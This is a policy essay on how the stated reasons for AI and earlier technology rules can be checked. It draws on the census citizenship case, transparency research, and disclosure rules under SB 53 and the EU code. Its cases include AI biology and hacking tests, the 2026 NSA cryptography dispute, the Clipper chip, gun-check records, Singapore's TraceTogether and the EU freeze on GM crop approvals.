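In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census didn't match the evidence. Internal documents showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department did so only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General, and it declined the Census Bureau's offer to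 discuss other ways of getting the data. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the reason "seems to have been contrived".

The Court didn't forbid the question itself, and it accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. Ross could have tried again with a better explanation, but the administration was short of time and gave up that July.

Ross's reason was specific enough to be discredited. If he had said only that the question served the public interest, the refusal to discuss alternatives would have proved little. A detailed threat model opens a regulator's reasons to the same kind of check. A regulator that claims to fear attacks on hospitals will have trouble explaining why it turned down a cheaper way to prevent them.

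But the judges could make the comparison because a lawsuit had forced the government to hand over thousands of pages, which citizens rarely see. The case also concerned a decision by a government department, and American courts are much less willing to strike down a statute because legislators hid their motives. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas warned that opponents of a policy can easily allege pretext. Opponents of AI rules could use such claims to delay every rule in court, including those whose stated reasons are sincere.

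### Explaining reasons and opening the process

Transparency can mean explaining the reasons for a decision or letting people watch officials reach it. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) compared the two in experiments using invented stories about school decisions. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but decision-makers who met behind closed doors could also improve their standing by carefully justifying the result afterwards. Full openness did better only when the decision-makers behaved almost ideally, weighing each other's arguments on their merits.

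*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found something similar using two scenarios in which officials made a decision with an algorithm, one about a refused visa and the other about suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than giving people access to the algorithm did, though the effects differed between the scenarios. Both studies suggest that a regulator would gain more from publishing a clear threat model than from publishing the minutes of its meetings.

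Other results are less encouraging. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, ran the same three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had weak effects on trust in both countries and sometimes reduced it, with larger reductions in South Korea. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, found that openness did less good when a decision weighed human life or well-being against money than when it concerned areas such as culture and leisure. AI safety regulators also weigh human life and well-being against money, and a candid threat model would have to state how much risk the regulator accepts.

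People may also agree to a request just because it comes with a reason. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 93% agreed when she added the empty reason that she had to make copies, and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she had 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), but saying she was in a rush raised agreement to 42%. The experiment had only 120 participants, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it suggests that people can accept an empty reason if they think little is at stake.

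None of these experiments tested a reason that participants already suspected of being false. Terwel's work on stated motives suggests that suspicious listeners may trust an explanation less if it cites only noble motives. The case for publishing a threat model therefore rests mainly on what critics and their experts can do with it, which a survey of readers' first reactions can't measure.

### What developers and regulators have to publish

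Current rules mostly require developers to publish, and they require less of the officials who enforce them:

| Rule | Developers publish | Only officials receive | Officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, which for large developers summarises catastrophic risks | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from models that a large developer uses internally | A yearly summary of incidents that names nobody, from 2027 |
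| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports | A yearly report from a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice | A summary of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce a risk | The full framework and model report | Nothing, since the code covers only developers |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they judge a model's dangers, but not to say who might misuse the model or what evidence would change their minds. They may black out passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The ban covers exaggeration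 too, so it offers something to people who think laboratories inflate the danger, though no equivalent ban applies to officials.

The EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, comes closest to requiring a threat model, since it asks developers to work out how a model could lead to serious harm. The four risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation will worry people who fear censorship, because it includes persuasion that distorts the beliefs of large populations. They have good reason to want the detailed reasoning published, but most of it goes to the EU's AI Office.

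California's legislators stated the danger they were acting on, but their findings cover hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a sentence rather than a threat model. US federal agencies have a stronger duty. When they make a regulation, they normally have to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain the final rule's basis and purpose, and courts expect them to disclose the studies they relied on. These requirements don't apply to military and foreign affairs, or when an official privately asks a company to stop something, because that isn't a regulation.

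Officials seem to use informal methods with AI. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it's unclear why officials keep it quiet. He also thinks the government's recent work with the laboratories on encryption was smart. Even if he is right, citizens can't compare a rule with its reason when they don't know that either exists.

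### Warnings about biology

Anyone who publishes a threat model risks being visibly wrong. In June 2023, researchers at MIT described a class exercise in which chatbots suggested, within an hour, four potential pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could say what the students would have found with a search engine. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that there was a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two to three years.

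Controlled studies have found little evidence that AI models help people plan an attack or produce a virus. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported no statistically significant difference between teams that planned a fictional attack with a language model and teams that used the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested real laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI models while attempting tasks related to producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

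Those percentages amount to four people against five, so the trial could have missed even a doubling. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from the very start of Amodei's two to three years, and later ones are far more capable. The trial therefore doesn't refute him, but it is evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already made novices dangerous.

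In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. This is a defensible way to handle a possible catastrophe, but it makes the precaution almost impossible to withdraw. If a study finds no benefit for novices, the model might still help trained biologists, and if a study finds none for them either, the next model might help. A regulator that adopts the same standard should say openly that its rule is a precaution taken under uncertainty. Otherwise sceptics will see officials keeping a rule after studies have failed to support the stated reason for it.

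Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms do harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false. In experiments by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, people trusted forecasts more and made better decisions when the forecasts included a probability. Biological attacks are too rare for officials to check their percentages as tornado forecasters can. But an official who had said "20% by 2026" would have lost less credibility from the Hong trial than one who had announced that the danger had arrived.

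### A warning about hacking that held up

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations in attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The warning had a deadline that people could check, but it didn't define what would count as success.

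The evidence came a little over five months later, on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get through the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The harder network, called Zero Energy, had been through a security review, and the institute had not planted a way in, according to its abstract for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo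 News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

This strongly supports the capability entry in the hospital example, but gives weaker support for the steps to harm. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A gang attacking a real supplier would face defenders and would first need a model without working safeguards. Because the institute disclosed these conditions, sceptics can adjust for them themselves.

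A determined sceptic could still object that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the five agencies giving the warning, advised the institute on the simulated networks used in the test. Having a university or a foreign institute repeat the test would answer that objection.

The result also shows how quickly a reassuring finding can become outdated. If the regulator in the example had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, its failures would have supported withdrawing the rule, but a later model from the same company would then have succeeded every time. A withdrawal test should therefore use the strongest current models, and officials should repeat it for a while before acting on it.

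### The cryptography dispute

Some evidence of danger would itself be dangerous to publish, so officials can have a legitimate reason to keep it secret. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, provided examples of both published and withheld evidence in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Outsiders could easily check the HAWK result by running code that recovers secret keys, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, whereas checking the AES result required expert judgement.

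In November Anthropic had a more alarming result, about the lattice mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It showed the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it two weeks later. The same day, those cryptographers released the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which found the attack far less practical than ones already known. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer. For comparison, the 10^26 operations in SB 53's compute threshold are about 2^86. The group advised everyone to keep adopting the new standards.

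Outside review didn't prevent a panic. Rumours of a broken cipher were already circulating when the review group announced itself and promised a statement. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. She argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that everyone should have waited for the findings.

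The government then acted on evidence that nobody had published. On 2 December the NSA, which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to the new standards. Together with two other government bodies, it said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the advice to Anthropic's lattice papers. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times had reported by 4 December that unpublished breakthroughs prompted the warning. A day later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to weaknesses unrelated to the papers. Researchers at the two companies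 had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Readers who had relied on the early coverage were therefore judging the government's action against the wrong evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic said that the cryptographic weaknesses they found don't affect the new standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and gave no date for publishing more. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government said which standards were affected or how badly. Without those details, people online speculated, and some guessed that banks were days from disaster.

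The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. When Faisal described the story on 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but couldn't say whether every laboratory had agreed. Abdullahi (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* that by 7 December the agency was considering limits on such research.

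The public advice to replace the affected encryption fits the stated danger better than the request to pause does. An agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have little reason to give that advice, so it is good evidence of a protective motive. The request to pause is harder to interpret. It could keep the methods from Chinese spies, which VandeHei says some officials feared, but it would also give a code-breaking agency a privileged view of new ways to break codes. An agency might therefore make the request whether or not its stated reason was sincere.

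Experts also disagree about whether a pause would work. The cryptographer Goldwasser accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries can make the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The companies, which quoted her argument in their statement, have a commercial interest in continuing, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

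Citizens can draw some conclusions from what the companies do. Both say they had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now and have moved that up to the first half of 2027. The change costs money, and outsiders can verify part of it, because any computer that connects to a website can see which encryption the site offers. This is evidence that the companies believe the danger is real, but it doesn't show that a pause would reduce the danger.

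### Reviewers with clearance and promises with dates

A regulator rarely has to keep the whole threat model secret. In the hospital example, it might need to hide how the harm could be carried out, but it could publish who might cause it, at what scale, and what finding would end the rule. In the cryptography case, even naming the affected standard could help an attacker by showing where to look for a weakness. The NSA could still have published the terms of its request, how long it would last and what would end it.

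Outside reviewers with security clearance can examine the unpublished parts of a threat model. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reported on the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden had revealed. With access to classified files, it found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and a majority of its members recommended ending the programme. But President Trump dismissed three members in January 2025, leaving the board with too few to function properly.

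Reviewers of an AI rule would need protection from dismissal, and sceptics would need a say in choosing them. Otherwise the government that sceptics distrust would decide who gets clearance. Reviewers should also answer narrow questions, such as whether the cryptographic weaknesses justify a pause as well as an upgrade. If they were asked only whether the weaknesses are real, they could honestly say yes and appear to endorse the pause.

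A government or company can also commit to publishing the evidence on a set date. Security researchers already do this with software flaws. Google's Project Zero team, for example, generally gives a supplier 90 days to fix one before disclosing it. The date is harder to set for encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading by mid-2027, but Otto reports a target of 2029 for Google and a deadline of 2030 for the federal government. Disclosure could also let anyone who has stored intercepted messages decode them, however quickly the messages' owners upgrade.

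The companies could make the promise checkable by publishing a hash of their full report now. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing a single letter of the document produces a different hash. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that nobody rewrote it. The companies would add random text before hashing, so that outsiders couldn't test guesses about the contents, and use a hash function that the weaknesses don't affect. This would prove what the companies believed in 2026, though not that they were right. Officials could still classify the report before the release date, unless a law required them to explain any delay in public and get a reviewer's agreement.

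Publishing details on a set date suits dangers that people can fix before then. No upgrade protects everyone against a new pathogen, so instructions for making one would be as dangerous in 2035 as today. Regulators can still publish how much a model helps without ever publishing the details of what it helped with. Hong and colleagues, for example, reported success rates for each task without explaining how to do it.

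## What happened to earlier technology rules suspected of a hidden purpose?

Americans had to guess at the NSA's motives in 2026, when the agency reportedly asked two companies to pause their cryptography research. They had also had to guess at the government's motives in 1993, when it offered them a phone chip that would prevent eavesdropping by anyone but the government. People also suspected an unstated purpose behind gun-purchase checks in the United States, a contact-tracing app in Singapore and a freeze on genetically modified crops in the EU.

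These disputes lasted for years, so they can show whether officials kept to the limits they had accepted, which a survey experiment can't. They are weaker evidence about trust, because nobody assigned the safeguards at random and pollsters rarely asked the same question before and after. They are also famous partly because they went badly, and a safeguard that settled a suspicion would have attracted little attention.

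### Encryption in the United States, 1993 to 2000

The Clipper chip was meant to scramble phone calls. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, gave its purposes as protecting callers' privacy and letting police keep intercepting criminals' calls. Each chip had a secret key in two parts, which the government would store in separate databases. To listen to a call, investigators would need legal authority for a wiretap and both parts of the key.

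The Clipper chip's encryption was strong against everyone except the government. According to Idaho State University's *Clipper Chip Technology*, the NSA began designing the chip's cipher, SKIPJACK, in 1985 and gave it an 80-bit key. The federal standard at the time used 56 bits, so SKIPJACK had about 17 million times as many possible keys. But the NSA had classified the cipher, so buyers couldn't examine it.

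Some opponents feared officials would misuse the keys. Others thought the voluntary Clipper chip was a first step towards banning all other encryption. Jerry Berman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued at a House hearing that the chip would meet the government's security needs only if criminals used it, according to an archive kept by EFF. Since criminals could buy other encryption, a voluntary chip suited the stated purpose poorly, and a compulsory one would have suited it better. When asked whether it might restrict stronger encryption by law, the White House called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review.

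Documents released in 1995 made the second suspicion look reasonable. An FBI briefing paper from early 1993, before the announcement, argued that such technology would work only if the law required every encryption product to use it. The paper shows what the FBI wanted, but not that the president had agreed to it.

The government included several features to reassure people. The scheme was voluntary, it gave police no new wiretap powers, and outside experts would review the secret cipher. Each had a weakness:

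- The government would buy only Clipper phones, which didn't work with other encrypted phones, according to MIT CSAIL's *Clipper*, a lecture slide. A company that wanted secure calls with a federal agency therefore had little choice.
- The White House had promised that two independent entities would hold the keys. In 1994 the Attorney General chose the Treasury Department and NIST, the federal standards agency, as a timeline by the privacy group EPIC records. Both belonged to the executive branch, and the Treasury then ran the Secret Service, which investigates crimes.
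- NIST commissioned the outside review, which supported the proposal in July 1993. The reviewers had examined the strength of the cipher, while many critics were asking who would hold the keys.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip that lay outside its cipher. The chip sent a block of data that let police identify its key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected that block from forgery. Since a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, a computer could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The user would then have a strong cipher that the police couldn't unlock.

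A Time/CNN poll that year found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip after hearing it described. Few people bought the phones, and the plan collapsed by 1996. The government published SKIPJACK in 1998, and cryptographers soon found attacks on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full cipher. So the reviewers were apparently right, and the secrecy had raised suspicion about a sound part of the system.

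The government also used export law to promote the same idea. In the early 1990s companies could normally export mass-market software only if its keys had 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days using his institute's spare computers. In February 1994 the White House announced that companies could export products containing the escrow chip to most countries. From the end of 1996 they could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", another form of government access.

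That bargain was hard to reconcile with the stated reason for the limits. If 56-bit products were dangerous in foreign hands, a promise about future products didn't make them safer. The bargain makes sense if officials were using export permission to get access to keys. The government could reply that it had always stated both goals, and the 1993 announcement did mention exports and wiretaps together.

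The limits also soon became outdated. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 new rules let companies export products with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review.

Suspicion was only one reason for this retreat. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American software firms were lobbying against the controls, and online shopping needed protection. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though the full court later agreed to rehear the case. A 1996 report by the National Research Council had also recommended looser limits. Thirteen of its 16 authors had security clearance, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without seeing secret information, which weakened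 the government's claim to know something its critics didn't.

The Clipper case shows that reviewers have to answer the question sceptics are asking, but it doesn't show that people would reject every system of government access. A rule with a doubtful purpose can also do harm long after it ends. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many web browsers into using weak keys designed to comply with export rules.

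### Gun-purchase checks in the United States

Federal law bars some people, including those convicted of serious crimes, from owning guns. Since 1998, licensed dealers have had to check buyers through an FBI system, which usually returns a result within minutes. The stated purpose is to stop barred people from buying guns. Many gun owners suspect that officials want a list of them so that a later government can confiscate their guns.

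Congress had restricted the creation of a federal gun registry long before the FBI's background checks began. In 1978 the Treasury proposed that gun dealers report their sales to a central computer. Congress responded by cutting the responsible agency's budget and barring it from spending money to centralise dealers' records. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 banned new regulations that would create a registry of guns, owners or sales. (A separate registry for machine guns and some other weapons dates from 1934.) The Brady Act of 1993, which led to the FBI's background check system, barred the government from using the system to build a registry and required the government to destroy the records of approved sales.

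The Brady Act didn't say how quickly the FBI had to destroy its records of approved gun sales. The FBI kept them for up to six months to audit its background check system, and in 2000 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to this practice from the National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby. The government cut the period to 90 days in 2001, and in 2004 Congress required the records to be destroyed within 24 hours.

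The shorter period reduced safety, because the FBI sometimes approves a sale and then learns that the buyer wasn't allowed to have a gun. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first six months of the 90-day policy. It found that the FBI had used the stored records to start 235 attempts to retrieve guns, and could not have started 228 of them if it had destroyed the records by the next day.

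The purpose limitation held after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FBI compared the names of 186 detainees with the records and found that two had been approved to buy guns. The Justice Department then stopped the searches, saying the law didn't allow them, even though its own lawyers had advised that some such use was lawful. Because few officials would voluntarily give up a lead in a terrorism investigation, this was strong evidence that the limit constrained them, at least under an Attorney General who sympathised with gun owners.

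When a gun dealer goes out of business, its sales records go to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which uses them to trace guns found at crime scenes. By late 2021 the ATF held about 920 million of these records, mostly as digital images. The agency says its staff can't search them by buyers' names. In 2016 the GAO found that two of the four ATF data systems it examined had not always complied with the restrictions. In one case, the ATF had kept a copy of some dealers' records on its own server for years before deleting it.

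Sceptics can point to the breaches in that audit, while defenders can point out that an outside body found them and that the ATF deleted the copy. But ordinary gun owners can't check that the software is unable to search by name, and that ability could be added later.

There is little evidence that the limits reduced suspicion. In an April 2013 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of American voters supported background checks on all gun buyers, but 48% thought the government could use the information from those checks to confiscate legally owned guns, while 38% disagreed. By then, the ban on regulations creating a registry was 27 years old and the 24-hour rule was nine. That month the Senate considered a bill that would have extended checks to gun shows and internet sales and made misusing records to create a registry a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Opponents still warned of a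 registry, and the bill got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

No one asked the same question in 1985, so suspicion might have been higher without the limits. Some legislators may also have voted for the Brady Act only because it contained them. Other things sustained the suspicion, including the gun lobby's campaigns and the growing link between gun ownership and party loyalty. People also feared what future governments might do, and no record-keeping rule could fully remove that fear because Congress can repeal its own ban.

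Since 91% of voters supported the checks and 48% saw a risk of confiscation, at least 39% must have held both views. A legislature may therefore be able to pass a rule without first removing suspicion of it, but organised opponents can still use that suspicion to block it.

### Singapore's TraceTogether app

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020, one of the first national apps for tracing contacts by Bluetooth. Each phone stored its own records and deleted them after 25 days. Hogan, Macedo and colleagues (2021), in *Contact Tracing Apps*, point out that this local storage protected only healthy users, because the law required anyone who tested positive to hand over their data.

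On 5 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for Singapore's TraceTogether contact-tracing app, told Parliament that its data was "only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). By then 1.5 million people had voluntarily downloaded the app. The government published its code so that outsiders could check what it collected, and later gave out small wearable tokens to people who didn't want to use a phone. That autumn it announced that people would have to use the app or token to enter many public places, and that it would relax Covid-19 restrictions further once 70% of the population had signed up.

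On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior minister, told Parliament in reply to a question about criminal investigations that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, under the Criminal Procedure Code (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The next day Balakrishnan told Parliament that he had not thought of the code when he made his promise (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). On 6 January the government revised the explanation of the programme that MDDI, the ministry for digital development, had issued the previous June (*Factsheet*, 2020), and added a note of the change.

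Anyone could confirm from the published code that the app collected no location data. But the power to demand the app's records came from a general law on criminal investigations, so publishing the code hadn't exposed the problem.

Critics also wanted to know when ministers had found out. According to Mothership (2021), Balakrishnan said in a speech on 2 February that a member of the public had asked him in late October about murder cases. He asked his staff and learnt that the code applied and that the police had already requested data once. He then discussed with colleagues whether to exempt the app. The parliamentary question that led to the disclosure came in early December.

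The opposition leader Pritam Singh noted that sign-ups had reportedly reached the 70% target on 21 December, two weeks before the disclosure (*COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, 2021). He said some Singaporeans suspected that the government had held the information back until the target was met. The dates are consistent with that suspicion, but also with a cabinet that couldn't agree on what to do. A minister who knew a promise was false could have corrected it before deciding on a new policy, and this delay of about two months is harder to excuse than the original mistake.

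Parliament passed a law within a month. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that officials could use personal tracing data only for contact tracing or for investigating seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. These limits overrode any other law, closing the gap that had caused the trouble. Misuse could bring a fine of up to S$20,000, four times the earlier maximum, or two years in prison. Officials also had to stop collecting the data and delete it once the pandemic ended.

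People disagreed about whether this law weakened or strengthened the protection. It fell short of the promise, which had allowed no police use at all. But the police could previously have demanded the data in any criminal investigation, so Singh's party supported the bill, although he would have preferred the original promise. A United Nations report called the programme an example of "surveillance creep". Singapore's ambassador in Geneva, Bhatia (2021), replied that the term was inaccurate and stressed that the law limited existing powers.

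In 2021 police in Western Australia used data from the state's check-in app in a murder investigation, and the state then banned such use completely. German law already forbade police from using check-in data, but police in Mainz still obtained it from a private app, Luca, to find witnesses to a death. They couldn't have got the same information from Germany's official tracing app, because it kept records of contacts on people's phones and had no central list.

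Singapore's usage figures look reassuring for the government. Participation was 78% at the time of the disclosure and 92% of people over six by the end of April 2021 (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, 2021). Only 1,155 users had asked to deregister by then. About 5,900, roughly 0.1% of users, did so between January 2021 and April 2022 (Teo, *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*, 2022).

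But these figures show little about trust, because people increasingly needed the app or token to go shopping. Singh had heard of users who turned off Bluetooth as soon as they entered a building. One woman told researchers that she could leave her token at home. RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021), from a Singapore research institute, summarises a news report that some people had limited their use of TraceTogether. Nobody seems to have published how many did.

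Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at a large hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. They scored people's stated concerns by adding up the positive or negative value of each word. Average scores were lowest in January 2021, while use of the app was rising. In January and February, 16% of the phrases people used about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code. However, scores had already begun to fall when the government announced compulsory check-ins, and adding up word values is a crude way to measure feeling. Mentions of secure data collection rose from 6% to 13% during the study, so some people apparently became more confident.

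A later survey helps explain why people responded so differently. In *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked 626 users in early 2021 how much they trusted the government, and asked them six months later about their privacy concerns. Users with more trust were less concerned (a standardised coefficient of −0.39). But privacy concerns hardly affected whether people intended to keep using the app (−0.07), while its perceived benefits had a much larger effect (0.53). In follow-up interviews, one woman said she felt betrayed by the disclosure about the police, while a man who trusted the government said that only criminals should worry. The first survey took place just after the disclosure, so the study can't show how much trust the government had lost.

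Singapore's government might have lost users if it had said from the start that police could get data from its contact-tracing app. *Apps Against the Spread* (Utz and Becker, 2020) surveyed about 1,000 people each in Germany, the United States and China. Germans were much less willing to use an app that might pass data to the police or private companies, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *App-cepted?* (2023). In China people were sceptical only of companies. But Singh said a few Singaporeans had told him they would have accepted police use for the seven crimes if the government had announced it at the beginning. A sincere government should still have preferred having fewer users, because its promise meant little if a routine police request could break it.

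The government kept its promise to shut the programme down, though slowly. A minister decided that the systems were no longer needed after 5 January 2024, and officials had deleted the data by 1 February, except for data from a murder case in May 2020. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the police will keep that data indefinitely because it may be needed if someone challenges the conviction years later. The reason is fair, but keeping the data departs from the 2021 assurance that data used in investigations would be deleted when court proceedings ended.

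In March 2024 the health minister proposed repealing the purpose limitation, since no data was left for it to protect. He argued that the law would be obsolete in the next pandemic and that the government would return to Parliament for new legislation "if necessary" (Ong, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, 2024). If officials launch another app before Parliament passes a new law, users will again have to rely on a promise about how their data will be used.

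### Modified crops in the European Union

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, for example to resist insects. The EU approved several in the 1990s, then stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 five member states, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU never formally adopted a freeze. According to UNCTAD, a United Nations trade body, the EU's stated position was that it had a right to make sure modified products reached the market only after a careful assessment of their risks.

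Exporting countries suspected that the EU's rules on biotech products were a form of trade protection. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and American officials estimated that their farmers were losing about $300 million a year in maize sales. The US trade representative's *Biotechnology Facts* (2006) said that the EU had acted "without any scientific, health or environmental basis". According to *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, Argentina and Canada also claimed that the EU treated imports worse than its own products.

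The WTO published its panel's ruling on 29 September 2006. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* reports that the panel found a general freeze on EU approvals of biotech products between June 1999 and August 2003, although the EU had "categorically denied" that one existed. The panel concluded that the freeze had caused undue delay, in breach of the EU's trade obligations. IISD, a research institute, reported that in its provisional ruling the panel also found undue delays for 24 individual products and insufficient scientific evidence for bans that some member states had imposed on approved crops.

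The ruling didn't settle the EU's motive. The panel rejected the claim of discrimination because the complainants hadn't shown that the EU treated products differently because they were foreign, rather than because people thought modified products were less safe. It didn't rule on whether modified food was safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, by the advocacy group Oakland Institute, stresses that other moratoria might still be justified. The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004, before the ruling, starting with a type of sweet maize, so the panel asked for nothing more on the general freeze.

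Trade patterns also don't settle whether the freeze was protectionist. European farmers grow maize but hardly any soya. The EU kept importing large amounts of modified soya for animal feed while shipments of American maize collapsed, as a protectionist would want. But the EU had approved the soya in 1996, before the freeze, and the freeze also held up products from European companies. Public opinion explains the freeze at least as well. In March 1996 the British government, after years of reassurance, admitted that a fatal human brain disease was probably linked to cattle with "mad cow" disease. Governments across Europe then had a strong reason to avoid approving any unfamiliar food.

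The suspicion was difficult to test because the freeze was unofficial. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a United Nations information service, the freeze worked through acts and omissions by the five governments, the European Commission, or both. Nobody had formally adopted it, so nobody had to publish reasons or evidence for it. A published safety decision would at least have let the exporters' scientists check the argument.

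In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), largely in response to mad cow disease. EFSA's scientists assess risks, but the Commission and member states decide what to allow. New rules on labelling and tracing genetically modified (GM) products took effect in 2004. These changes met the main demands of the governments behind the freeze on new GM approvals and are probably the main reason it ended, although the WTO case added pressure.

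Trust in genetically modified food did not recover. In EU-wide surveys, 62% of people were worried about genetically modified ingredients in 2005 and 66% in 2010. In another 2010 EU survey, opponents outnumbered supporters three to one. People thought better of institutions than of the product. In 2019, 58% said they trusted EU institutions for information on food risks, while 82% trusted scientists. Since the EU didn't ask these questions before the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) existed, the figures can't show whether the new authority helped.

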